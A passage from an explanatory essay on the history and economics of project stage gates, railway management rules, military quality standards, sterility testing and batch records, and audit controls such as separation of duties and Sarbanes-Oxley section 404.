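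NASA adopted a similar scheme in 1965 with four phases: studies, definition, design, and development with operations. The stated aim of its *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* was to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to take a project. Webb himself wanted the phases because he felt he was signing approvals without knowing what he was approving, and each phase gave him another chance to find out. This supports the second proposed reason for gates, that leaders adopt them when they have too much work to supervise in person.

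NASA's costs in the 1960s suggest that defining a project first helps limit cost growth. When NASA began without a settled spacecraft design, as with Surveyor and the Nimbus weather satellites, the cost of each spacecraft grew to at least four times the first estimate. When the design already existed, as with the Relay and Syncom communications satellites, the cost grew to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the estimate. The projects with settled designs were probably also easier, so the true benefit is likely smaller than this gap.

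Companies use a different kind of gate, most of them influenced by Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor who developed his method in the 1980s. *The Stage-Gate Model* describes five stages that follow the initial idea for a product: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage, the project team meets the senior managers who control the necessary people and money. The managers review a list of results agreed in advance and ask whether the project is ready and still worth pursuing. They can approve it, cancel it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. If they approve it, they must also commit the staff and budget. Cooper compares this to stud poker, in which players bet more as they see more cards.

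NASA's engineering reviews check whether a design meets its requirements at an acceptable risk. A product can pass that sort of test and still be stopped at one of Cooper's gates, because too few customers want it or because another project would make better use of the engineers. NASA makes funding decisions too, which its project management handbook, NASA (2014), calls key decision points and has managers record in a decision memorandum. But the handbook treats the engineering review as a separate exercise that informs the decision. This separation makes it harder for a manager who wants the project to continue to obscure whether it works.

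Cooper reports that 88 per cent of American firms developing new products use the stage-gate method and that it often shortens development by 30 per cent. These figures appear on a page owned by a company that sells the method, and the firms that reported the benefits were not part of a controlled comparison. Wide adoption could also result from firms copying one another.

### Why drug companies test in phases

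In drug trials, stages limit the number of people exposed to harm as well as the money spent. American regulations describe three phases before a drug goes on sale. In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and what doses are safe. In Phase 2, they test it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what its common side effects are. In Phase 3, they test it on several hundred to several thousand patients to gather the evidence needed to weigh benefit against risk.

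Different parties control the gates in this process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block the first human trial and halt any later one, and it alone decides whether the drug may go on sale. Between phases, though, the decision to continue is mostly the company's, made for commercial as well as medical reasons.

The modern system dates from a 1962 law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which followed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that pregnant women also took for morning sickness, and it left more than 10,000 children worldwide with severe birth defects. It never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. But the law then let applications take effect automatically unless the FDA objected by a deadline. The manufacturer had also already sent the drug to more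 than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental product.

The new law required the FDA's positive approval, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected. It also required substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works, and it tightened supervision of drug factories. The FDA set out the three phases in regulations the following year. Thalidomide got the law passed, but most of the law's provisions had other origins. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over its prices. The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

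### What stopping early saves

The financial argument for stages is simple enough to work through. Suppose a project has three stages that cost 10, 30 and 100. Half of all projects deserve to pass the gate after the first stage, and 30 per cent of those deserve to pass the gate after the second. (These rates are invented, but they resemble those for drugs. The American biotechnology trade body BIO found that about 52 per cent of drugs moved from phase 1 to phase 2 between 2011 and 2020, and 29 per cent from phase 2 to phase 3.)

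Every project spends 10 on the first stage. Half go on to the second stage and spend 30, which adds 15 to the average. The 15 per cent that reach the last stage spend 100, which adds another 15. Expected spending per project started is therefore 40. Without gates, every project would run to the end and spend 140.

That calculation assumes that every gate decision is correct. Suppose instead that each gate wrongly stops one in five of the projects that deserve to pass. Then 40 per cent of projects reach the second stage and 9.6 per cent reach the third, so expected spending falls further, to 31.6. A manager who looked only at spending would think the gates had improved. The table assumes that every project deserving to pass both gates succeeds if it reaches the end.

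| | No gates | Gates that never err | Gates that each stop one good project in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected spending per start | 140 | 40 | 31.6 |
| Successes per 100 starts | 15 | 15 | 9.6 |
| Spending per success | 933 | 267 | 329 |
| Net value per start if a success is worth 1,000 | 10 | 110 | 64.4 |
| Net value per start if a success is worth 3,000 | 310 | 410 | 256.4 |

When a success is worth 1,000, the mistaken stops cut the gain from gates almost in half, from 100 to 54.4. If a success is worth more than about 2,000, the flawed gates do worse than no gates, because the lost successes are worth more than the savings.

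This changes if money is scarcer than ideas. A budget of 1,400 pays for ten projects without gates, which yield 1.5 successes on average. With the flawed gates, it pays for about 44 starts, which yield just over four. Rejecting some good projects therefore does less harm to an organisation with plenty of candidates than to one with a single promising project. The figure of 140 somewhat overstates the cost of working without gates, since people do abandon hopeless projects without a formal meeting. Real gates also cost money and cause delay, unlike those in the example.

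### Do errors cost more the later people find them?

A second economic argument is that a fault costs far more to fix late than early. The best-known figures are from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who gathered data from companies including IBM and TRW. His *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) reported that fixing a mistaken requirement in a large project could cost about 100 times as much after delivery as at the start. For small projects the ratio was nearer four or five. Late fixes cost more because other people have already designed, built and tested things on the assumption that the requirement was right. The same problem hurt Schriever's missile programme.

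Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on newer data in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), using 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged the time they spent on each fault. Resolving a fault in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving it soon after it was introduced.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The developers in the newer study followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with many early inspections, which may have removed the faults that would have grown expensive. Their logs also mostly cover faults found before release, whereas Boehm's highest ratios concern software already in use. Boehm's comparison also has a weakness, because faults that survive until delivery may be harder ones that would have cost more to fix at any time. Menzies and colleagues do show that the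 100-to-1 ratio is not a general law of software, so quoting it doesn't justify a gate. The argument remains strong where a stage commits people to something they can't easily undo, such as a launch base or a factory.

### The case against stages

Some of the projects that made project management famous did not work in phases. *Lost Roots*, by Lenfle and Loch, argues that the great projects of the 1940s and 1950s set out to do things that nobody yet knew how to do. They succeeded by trying several solutions in parallel and modifying them through trial and error, as when Schriever had Titan developed in case Atlas failed. Phased planning requires a clear definition at the outset, which such projects can't provide. In Lenfle and Loch's account, phased planning became the standard because McNamara's Pentagon wanted control, and NASA and the new professional associations then spread it.

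Air Force officers had said something similar at the time. Colonel Jewell Maxwell cited an estimate that Rubel's rules would add six to nine months to one missile programme, and warned against insisting on a final definition "when data are most meager". Colonel Otto Glasser feared that an idea that had to pass a series of boards and panels would end up using only technology that none of them objected to. Both men were defending their service's independence, but the overruns of the 1950s don't show they were wrong. A programme can be wasteful and still be the fastest way to learn whether something is possible. Governments again risked waste for the sake of speed in 2020, when they paid companies to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before the trials had finished.

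More recently, Cooper himself has become a critic. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) complain that in many firms "getting through the gate" has become the definition of winning, and that teams spend time on slides and rehearsals that they could have spent with customers. (A presentation can also obscure a danger, as it did in the review before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch.) They add that only 30 per cent of projects that firms approve for development succeed in the market. They propose reversing the default, so that managers let a project continue unless they have a good reason to stop it. Managers would use the meeting to choose the next experiment.

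The 30 per cent figure doesn't show that gates fail, because nobody knows how the rejected products would have sold. The argument about cost is stronger. Cooper and Zhao point out that AI tools let firms build and test prototypes in days. If the three stages in the worked example cost 1, 3 and 10, perfect gates would save only 10 per start, and the flawed gates would do worse than no gates once a success was worth about 200. Cheaper experiments therefore weaken the case for stopping projects early, as long as a failed experiment does no serious harm.

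The article acknowledges that reversing the default is risky, because projects that advance by short cycles of work can turn into a "perpetual-go machine" that nobody ever stops. It proposes that managers watch a few measures on a live dashboard and call a review when these worsen. It reports finding no commercial product that does this for new-product development, so the proposal is largely untested.

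### What the Pentagon is doing with its milestones

The largest American weapons programmes still follow a system derived from McNamara's. At Milestone A officials decide whether to mature the technology, at Milestone B whether to begin full development, and at Milestone C whether to start production. Skipping ahead is still expensive. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start producing the F-35 fighter so early in its testing "acquisition malpractice".

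Passing a milestone also doesn't guarantee that a project will stay on budget or keep its approval. Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman missile, passed Milestone B in 2020. By July 2024 its estimated cost had risen by 81 per cent, to about $141 billion. The Pentagon could have stopped the programme but let it continue because it judged the missile essential. It withdrew the Milestone B approval and sent the programme back to be restructured.

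Reformers have mostly tried to move these decisions closer to the people running the programmes. Since 2015 Congress has allowed some prototypes and quick purchases to bypass most of the milestone process if they can be finished within about five years. An executive order of April 2025 required the Pentagon to review its major programmes and consider cancelling any that were more than 15 per cent late or over budget, so that stopping a programme depends on its results as well as on scheduled reviews. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that new portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related weapons, would be able to trade cost, speed and performance against one another without long chains of approval.

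As announced, the reform changes who decides and how many people must agree first, but keeps the decisions to begin development and production. Schriever won much the same freedom in 1955. It sped up his missiles, but within five years his programme needed a change board to establish what it had built.

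## Why did growing volume lead to written procedure?

A missile programme is one enormous job, whereas a railway repeats the same few jobs, such as getting two trains past each other on a single track. On a short line, a manager can deal with each problem in person. American railways outgrew this in the 1840s and 1850s. The written controls they adopted are some of the best evidence for the second proposed reason for gates, that organisations turn to formal controls when they have too much work to supervise directly.

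### A collision on the Western Railroad

On 5 October 1841 two passenger trains collided at full speed on a single track at Chester, Massachusetts. The crash killed a child and a conductor named Warren, and injured several passengers. The Western Railroad had opened the last part of its line to the New York border only the day before.

The company already had written rules. According to Bliss's *Historical Memoir of the Western Railroad* (1863), they required the conductor Warren, whose eastbound train was 50 minutes late at Chester village, to wait there for the westbound train, but he kept going. The chief engineer had also sent Warren a written order to wait an hour at Pittsfield if he was delayed, and to run an hour behind schedule from there. Another conductor, Lee, carried the order west on the morning train and met Warren at Pittsfield, but did not give it to him. The accident therefore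 involved a failed handoff as well as a broken rule, and Bliss mentions no arrangement for confirming that Warren had the order.

Bliss was the company's general agent at the time, so he was not a neutral witness. He reports that a state legislative committee investigated four accidents on the line and was not convinced that the directors' neglect had caused them.

The business historian Alfred Chandler described the company's response in *The Visible Hand* (1977). Within two months, the Western had a report on avoiding collisions. It then split its line into three divisions, each with its own managers for train movements, track and engines, who answered to a headquarters in Springfield. Conductors got detailed instructions for delays and breakdowns. Chandler considered the Western the first American business to run on a formal structure of salaried managers, and he gave safety as the reason.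 The company already had printed rules before the crash, so the larger change was making particular people responsible for ensuring that crews followed them.

### McCallum's divisions and reports

The New York and Erie Railroad had nearly 500 miles of track, about three times as much as the Western. In 1851 its superintendent, Charles Minot, was a passenger on a westbound train waiting at a station for an eastbound one still hours away. Scientific American's *How Trains are Moved by Telegraphic Signals* describes how he telegraphed the agent at Port Jervis, further up the line, to hold all eastbound trains there until his own arrived. The agent replied at once, so Minot knew the agent had received the order before he acted on it.

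The telegraph soon brought more news than headquarters could use. Daniel McCallum, who took charge of the Erie Railroad's operations in 1854, received a stream of reports about accidents and late trains, and one late train could delay many others. *Big data in the age of the telegraph* (Rosenthal, 2013) quotes his remark that the superintendent of a 50-mile road "may be almost constantly upon the line", but nobody could do that on the Erie. McCallum gave daily scheduling to the superintendents of five divisions, who were closer to the trains and had better information. He drew this organization as a tree, with the directors at the roots and the divisions as branches.

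McCallum's rules specified who could decide what. One of them, reproduced in Quotewise's *Daniel McCallum*, created a gate for slow trains that a faster train was due to overtake. On reaching the station where the faster train was scheduled to pass, the slow train's conductor had to report to the division superintendent and wait until it had passed, unless the superintendent gave special orders.

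Every hour, operators telegraphed the positions of all passenger trains and the main freight trains. According to the extracts on Quotewise, conductors had to explain a delay only when a passenger train was more than ten minutes late or a freight train more than half an hour late. The general superintendent therefore did not have to read about trains that were running normally. McCallum also compared the divisions' costs, partly to encourage their managers to compete.

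It is hard to tell how well this worked. The Erie's locomotive engineers went on strike over McCallum's rules in 1854 and 1856, and he left in 1857. The company went bankrupt in 1859, although its debts and a financial panic were major causes. Other railways still found the model attractive. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted a similar organisation in 1857, and *The Railroads* (Chandler, 1965) finds that divisions were in general use by the end of the 1870s.

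### Was it danger or size?

On a single-track railway, opportunities for collision grow faster than traffic. Each time two opposing trains meet, they could collide if someone misreads the timetable. Suppose *n* trains a day leave each end of a line, evenly spaced around the clock, and each takes *T* hours to cross it. A train meets every opposing train that leaves within *T* hours of its own departure, before or after, so there are *Tn²*/12 meetings a day. With a 12-hour journey and three trains each way, there are nine. Doubling the length of the line doubles the number of meetings, but doubling the number of trains quadruples it.

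Steamboat lines were dangerous businesses that stayed small, so they help separate the effect of danger from the effect of size. Their boilers exploded often enough that Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852. But the largest line on the western rivers had only six boats, and Chandler estimates that its total costs would rarely have exceeded $175,000 a year. The Western Railroad spent that much on wages alone in 1850, and the Pennsylvania Railroad's transportation department had a payroll of more than $1 million in 1854. Steamboat owners did not build up layers of salaried managers as the railways did, and the pressure for safety led to government inspectors instead. The comparison is imperfect because trains, unlike boats, can't steer around each other.

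Some of the growth had little to do with collisions. When Bliss stepped down as the Western's president in 1846, citing his health and the pressure of business, he listed the duties of the job in a letter to stockholders. They included mail contracts, lawsuits in every county on the line, reports to two state legislatures and agreements on charges with four connecting railways, soon to be at least eleven. He left out the care of the trains because that was the superintendent's work. McCallum's figures for cost per ton-mile were also no help in preventing crashes.

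Danger seems to have determined when the Western acted and what its first rules covered. Size better explains why railways, including those that had not had a famous collision, later added divisions, regular reports and cost accounts. The Baltimore & Ohio, for example, adopted a new written system of management in 1847 as it planned to extend its line across the mountains.

Railways also copied one another's rules, partly for safety and sometimes under pressure. By the late 1870s they were sharing track while working to different rules, which was dangerous because a crew on another company's track needs to know what the signals mean. *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* describes how the Pennsylvania Railroad used both persuasion and coercion to get other companies to accept common rules based on its own.

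### Rules, files and unusual cases

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of this way of working in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. In his account, each official in a bureaucracy has a fixed area of responsibility, applies general rules that a newcomer can learn, and keeps written records in files. The rules let two officials who have never met decide similar cases in the same way, and the files let one take over a case that the other began. Weber said that officials decide "without regard for persons", meaning that they consider the case's category and ignore who is asking.

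Weber attributed bureaucracy more to tasks becoming more demanding and varied than to their growing volume, and pointed out that some large states had managed without much of a bureaucracy. This fits the railways fairly well. The Erie had to coordinate its many trains over hundreds of miles, which a stagecoach company with the same number of departures would not have had to do.

Deciding by category can go wrong when a case fits its category badly. The sociologist Robert Merton gave an example in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot, had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials held that he had broken his residence by leaving the country to fly for Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. They applied the rule correctly, but an official who knew Balchen and was free to use judgement would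 probably have approved him.

McCallum's slow-train rule was a partial remedy. It settled ordinary cases in advance and left the rest to the superintendent, whose time then went to the trains that needed thought. But this works only if someone notices that a case is unusual, and nobody noticed that about the bypass at Flixborough.

### Twenty steps, ten thousand jobs

Simple arithmetic shows why personal supervision breaks down. If a job has *n* steps that each go right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the whole job goes right with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 steps that are each 99.9 per cent reliable, this is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 per cent, so roughly one job in fifty fails. The last column of the table assumes that a supervisor takes five minutes to check a job.

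| Jobs a day | Failed jobs a day | Hours needed to check every job |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 10 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 833 |

When there are 50 jobs a day, one supervisor can check them all in the morning and spend the afternoon finding out what went wrong with the bad one. At that rate, checking 10,000 jobs a day would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. They would need to agree on what to look for, or the result would depend on who checked each job.

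Errors are rarely independent in practice. A tired worker may get several steps of the same job wrong, and then the same number of errors spoils fewer jobs. If all the errors fell in the same few jobs, only 0.1 per cent of jobs would fail, or ten a day out of 10,000. The failure rate can't exceed 2 per cent however the errors are distributed, so the table shows close to the worst case.

An advantage of high volume is that patterns of failure show up quickly. If 60 of the day's 198 failures happened at step seven, a manager with a record of each step could see that by evening. With one failure a day, the same pattern would take months to show. Adding steps to a job has much the same effect as adding jobs. A product that needs 2,000 operations, each 99.9 per cent reliable, is error-free only about 14 per cent of the time. A buyer of complicated weapons can therefore have this problem even with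 a small order.

### From inspecting products to inspecting suppliers

Before the Second World War, the American government inspected every military item it bought. The war made this impossible. It had never made sense for products that a test destroys, since firing every shell to check it would leave none to use. *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024) traces the military sampling standards to munitions and other products of this kind.

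In 1942 the US Army published tables that told inspectors how many items to take from a batch and how many defects to allow. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a study for the Pentagon, describes such plans, which accepted a batch with three defects in the sample and rejected it with four. If the sample is 200 items (an invented figure), a batch with 1 per cent of its items defective passes about 86 per cent of the time, and a batch with 4 per cent defective passes only about 4 per cent of the time. Suppliers with a poor record faced stricter requirements. Richter and Lorber credit sampling with better products and far fewer government inspectors, though sampling can easily miss rare defects.

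Sampling still examined only finished goods. In the early 1950s the Air Force found that this gave too little evidence about aircraft and missiles, so it began to require its main contractors to control their engineering and production. The other services did something similar, and in 1959 the Pentagon issued a common specification, MIL-Q-9858, *Quality Program Requirements*. The government now evaluated a contractor's procedures as a partial substitute for detailed inspection of the product, which gave it a gate for the whole factory. Document Center's *MIL-Q-9858 Quality Program Requirements* notes that a government representative could disapprove a quality programme whose procedures did not achieve their objectives.

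Quality Digest reports that the specification succeeded, especially in reducing inspection work, and that other agencies wrote their own versions. Many senior managers at contractors thought it an unnecessary expense, and they always ranked it high when surveyed about which requirements drove up costs. Richter and Lorber concede that its use may have been inefficient but say the products performed as expected. They give no failure rates to support this, and factories making aircraft and missiles continued to inspect everything at many stages, so it is unclear how much the written procedures contributed to that performance.

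The specification then spread abroad. NATO adopted the provisions of the 1963 revision in 1968, Britain's Ministry of Defence took over the NATO version in 1970, and the British Standards Institution followed with a standard in 1979. In 1987 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards for any kind of business. The US National Academies trace many parts of ISO 9000 back to the specification. Richter and Lorber compared MIL-Q-9858 with ISO 9001, the most comprehensive of the standards a supplier could be asked to meet, and found little difference except that ISO 9001 also covered design.

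By the 1990s the Pentagon's quality requirements were unusual among customers. A supplier that sold to both civilian and military buyers had to keep two sets of quality documents, which cost money and made nothing safer. In February 1994, according to Quality Digest's *International Standards*, the Pentagon allowed its suppliers to use ISO 9000 instead. The Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3), Military Specification* (1995) withdrew the old requirements from new designs and set their cancellation for October 1996. The Pentagon did not require suppliers to get outside certification to the ISO standards.

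Sampling, meanwhile, had become hard to defend politically. To a newspaper or a member of Congress, a plan that accepts a batch with three defects looks like a decision to pay for defective goods. Starting in 1987, the Pentagon removed the permitted defect levels from its specifications and allowed only plans that reject a batch if the sample contains any defect, but it gave little guidance on how to use them. Richter and Lorber found that contractors and government staff went back to inspecting every item in response, the expensive practice that sampling had replaced.

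### When the checkers run out of time

Written rules, like a supervisor, can fail to keep up with growing volume. By the summer of 1871 the Eastern Railroad of Massachusetts was running 192 trains a day, more than its timetable provided for, and it left conductors to look out for themselves under the printed rules. On 26 August an express ran into the back of a local train at Revere, near Boston, killing at least 29 people. A contemporary account in US Deadly Events' *1871 — Aug 26, Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station* complains that railway managers facing a new emergency were often better at finding objections to a new device than at overcoming them.

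Full-time checkers also have less time for each job as volume grows. If ten checkers work eight-hour shifts and 500 jobs arrive in a day, they can spend almost ten minutes on each. If 10,000 arrive, they have about 29 seconds for each. A signature on the form doesn't show how long the signer spent checking, and the same problem arises when people review the work of AI agents. Hiring more checkers gives them more time for each job, but then somebody has to supervise the checkers.

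## Why do auditors and regulators ask for records of each step?

Inspectors cannot tell whether a bottle of intravenous fluid is sterile by looking at it, however long they look, because the fluid can seem clear while bacteria multiply in it. A sterility test means opening the bottle, after which no hospital can use it. The factory can therefore test only a few bottles from each batch, and its confidence in the rest has to come from how it made them. Regulators, investors and courts have a similar difficulty because they judge work they did not see and often cannot repeat.

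### What a test of 20 bottles can find

Suppose 1 per cent of the bottles in a large batch are contaminated. A sample of 20 will contain only clean bottles about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so testing 20 bottles finds the contamination only about 18 per cent of the time. To find it 95 per cent of the time, the factory must test 299. The table repeats the calculation for other contamination rates, generously assuming that the laboratory never misses a contaminated bottle.

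| Share of bottles contaminated | Chance that a test of 20 finds it | Bottles needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 64 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 18 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002 per cent | about 3 million |

The last row is the usual target for drugs that manufacturers sterilise in their final containers. The limits of sterility testing were already known in 1970. BioPharm International's *Addressing limitations of sterility testing* credits D. Bryce with pointing out in 1956 that the samples were too small to give more than a rough estimate.

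Abbott Laboratories, which made about 45 per cent of the intravenous fluid sold in the United States, phased in a new liner for its bottle caps during 1970. The new liner lacked the old one's disc of natural rubber, which happened to inhibit two species of bacteria that grow well in sugar solution. Both species had multiplied in spilled solution in the factories, and the bottles drew bacteria into their caps as they cooled after sterilisation. Nurses who unscrewed a cap, added a drug and put the cap back could then transfer the bacteria to the fluid.

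By the end of March 1971, hospitals had reported 405 patients with bloodstream infections, none of which began after the recall on 22 March. A 1997 note to *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971), from the CDC, the American public health agency, puts the true total at between 2,000 and 8,000. About 10 per cent of the infected patients in the hospitals that investigators studied died while infected or soon afterwards, though the infection may not have caused every death.

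CDC's laboratory found the bacteria in the fluid of 13 of 1,825 bottles, or 0.7 per cent. At that rate, a test of 20 bottles would catch about one batch in eight. The official test was weaker because it had two steps, and it missed 98 per cent of batches in which 1 per cent of bottles were contaminated. Suppose a batch that fails gets another test of 20 bottles, in case the laboratory itself introduced the germ, and goes on sale if the second sample is clean. The batch is then stopped only if both samples include a contaminated bottle, which happens 3 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of bottles are contaminated.

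### Evidence about the process

Sterility tests are still useful, but the US Pharmacopeia, the official book of American drug standards, no longer treats them as the main evidence that a batch is sterile. Its chapter *Sterility Tests* attributes the sterility of a batch primarily to validation of the process. ISPE (2016), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, quotes the FDA's 1987 definition of validation as "establishing documented evidence" that a process will consistently make a product that meets its specification.

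Heat sterilisation shows why records of a process can be stronger evidence than tests of the product. Suppose each minute at the right temperature kills 90 per cent of the hardiest spores. A bottle that starts with a million spores has one left, on average, after six minutes. After 12 minutes, the chance that any spore survives is about one in a million. Engineers can calculate that chance by measuring the death rate in a laboratory and putting temperature probes in the coolest part of the steriliser. Confirming it by testing finished bottles would use up three million of them.

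The calculation applies to a batch only if that batch got its 12 minutes, so the factory needs a batch record to show that it did. American drug rules require one for every batch. It documents each significant step, with the date, the equipment, the batches of ingredients, the weights, the test results, and the people who did the step and checked it. It must also include a comparison of the actual and theoretical yields. If ingredients for 10,000 bottles produced 9,400, somebody has to explain the other 600. Before release, a quality control unit reviews the record and can reject the batch, which makes the review a blocking gate. The unit normally reports separately from production, and its reviewers have no production target to meet.

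FDA's first manufacturing rules required batch records in 1963, before the outbreak. According to GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012), regulators and manufacturers paid more attention to understanding the process in the 1970s, after a series of contaminated fluids. The 1987 definition came out of that period, and FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) replaced the guideline that contained it.

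Batch records would probably not have stopped the Abbott outbreak. The trouble began as the bottles cooled, so every chart could have shown a perfect heating cycle. The company needed to test the new cap liner before adopting it, much as Nypro needed to review its bypass. Records also help only if the people reading them believe them. In 1972, contaminated dextrose contributed to the deaths of five patients in Plymouth, England. The Clothier inquiry found that trapped air had kept the lower part of the steriliser too cool. An instrument had indicated the problem, but the staff assumed the instrument was faulty.

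### Who was responsible?

Patients and their families sued over the Abbott fluids, and the cases went to trial in 1976. A plaintiff had to prove that a particular batch was contaminated and that the patient had received fluid from it. Hospitals had seldom written down batch numbers, so few plaintiffs won. A nurse gains almost nothing from copying the number off a bottle, but a court may need it to decide a case five years later.

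Organisations can also suffer for keeping good records. Some hospitals recognised the outbreak because they tracked infections carefully, and they then faced newspaper headlines and lawsuits before courts cleared them. This gives regulators a reason to make records compulsory, because if record-keeping were voluntary, the organisations with most to hide would keep the fewest.

Compulsory records are only as reliable as the people who supply them. McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, reported assets of more than $87 million for 1937, but about $19 million of that did not exist. Its president, known as F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted fraudster. *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), which reprints the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, describes how he invented a trade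 in crude drugs. Supposedly, five Canadian suppliers held the drugs in their own warehouses, an agent shipped them straight to foreign buyers, and a Montreal banking firm handled the money, so nothing had to pass through a McKesson building. Invoices, contracts and forged credit reports backed up every deal.

Price, Waterhouse & Co. audited Musica's companies for 14 years and found the papers in order. When the fraud came out in December 1938, one of the firm's men called the fraudulent crude drug department "the best-run department in the business", according to Time's *ACCOUNTING*. Forged records can look orderly because forgers don't have to record late deliveries or disputed bills. The auditors spent about 97 per cent of their time on the company's other units, which were genuine.

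Price, Waterhouse had largely done what the profession then considered mandatory, though the SEC thought that more alert auditors would have noticed something wrong. Some accountants argued that only a check of every transaction could have exposed the fraud. The SEC disagreed, because the same staff would have read more of the same forgeries. Evidence from outside the company would have been more useful. For example, the foreign buyers were real firms that had done no such business with McKesson, so writing to them would very likely have alerted the auditors.

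Auditors had treated such letters as optional, along with attending the count of a client's stock. In 1939 their professional body made both accepted practice "wherever practicable and reasonable" (American Institute of Accountants, *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24*, 1948). It also insisted that existing methods had proved sufficient with very few exceptions, and warned that the new ones would cost businesses money. Coster or his comptroller had appointed McKesson's auditors by letter. The SEC proposed that directors who were not company officers should nominate the auditors, an early version of the modern audit committee.

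### Separation of duties and collusion

Three of Musica's brothers were behind what looked like separation of duties at McKesson's head office. Two worked there under false names, one as assistant treasurer and the other running shipping and the warehouse. The third ran the outside firms that sent in their own paperwork.

Hackett and Mobley, in *An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development of Internal Control*, trace internal control to the time when employers first hired others and found that trusting them completely was not the most profitable policy. The usual rule is that different people should authorise a transaction, hold the goods or money, and keep the books. A storekeeper who also keeps the stock book can take ten drums home and write ten fewer in the book. If a clerk in another office keeps the book, it will show ten more drums than are on the shelves. The book and the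 shelves will also differ if an honest storekeeper has miscounted, so the rule catches mistakes as well as theft.

Approval by a second person catches mistakes more reliably than fraud, because a dishonest clerk can look for an approver who will cooperate. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong amount in one payment out of 100, and an approver independently misses one wrong amount in ten. One payment in 1,000 then goes out wrong. Now suppose that 2 per cent of employees would steal if they could. If clerks and approvers are paired at random, both are willing in only one pair out of 2,500. But if a dishonest clerk can choose among ten approvers, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them is willing. The chance that a clerk is dishonest and has a willing partner then rises to about one in 270.

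In practice, a thief who needs ten colleagues' help is likely to get caught because any of them may report the theft, and much of the protection comes from this risk. David Clark and David Wilson, who adapted the accountants' rule for computer systems in 1987, suggested choosing the people for a sensitive operation at random, so that conspirators could not count on being assigned together. The economist Jean Tirole analysed the incentives to collude in 1986. If hiding something is worth $50,000 to an employee, the employee can offer the supervisor up to that much to keep quiet, so the employer may have to make honest reporting worth as much to the supervisor.

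Collusion defeats the control because the control depends on comparing two independent accounts of the same event. If two people agree on what to write, their accounts match, and an inspector sees stronger evidence than one person could have faked. Price, Waterhouse maintained that no practical system could withstand a conspiracy between a chief executive and key employees. The SEC replied that auditors should still detect gross overstatements, including those that came from collusion, and that their examination should extend to the company's highest officers. Both positions are reasonable, because the controls inside McKesson could not have stopped Musica, but he did not control everyone who could have contradicted him. Honest approvers can also all miss the same error, as when three people approved a mistaken Citibank payment in 2020.

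### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires evidence about a company's controls as well as its accounts. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, explains the section's two main parts. Under section 404(a), managers must say in each annual report whether their controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the year. They cannot call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a serious misstatement won't be prevented or caught in time. Under section 404(b), the company's independent auditor tests the controls and gives a separate opinion.

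If a company requires a second person to approve large payments, an auditor might pick 25 of the year's large payments and look for the approvals, then check whether one login could both create and approve a payment. These tests support an opinion about whether the control works, but they don't show that each payment was for something the company needed.

Small companies complained about the cost from the start, and Congress and the SEC have exempted many of them from the auditor's part of section 404. In a small sample that does not represent all companies, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then roughly levelled off. In an older GAO comparison, reported in Fox News' *Sarbanes Oxley takes toll on smaller firms*, the smallest companies paid $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13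 cents. Companies that small did not yet have to comply with section 404, so the gap reflects the fixed cost of any audit more than the cost of complying.

The benefits are harder to measure. GAO looked at 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts. Among those exempt from auditor testing, 73 per cent cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 per cent of the others. With groups of 56 and 44 companies, the difference could be due to chance, or to exempt companies being smaller.

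Peter Iliev (2010) made a fairer comparison, between companies just above and just below the original size threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but on balance the requirement lowered their market value. By contrast, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because of control problems they had not found or fixed. Iliev studied the requirement's first years, when costs were probably higher because regulators did not drop some unnecessary procedures until 2007. The later estimate holds only if auditors would have found the hidden problems and companies would then have fixed them.

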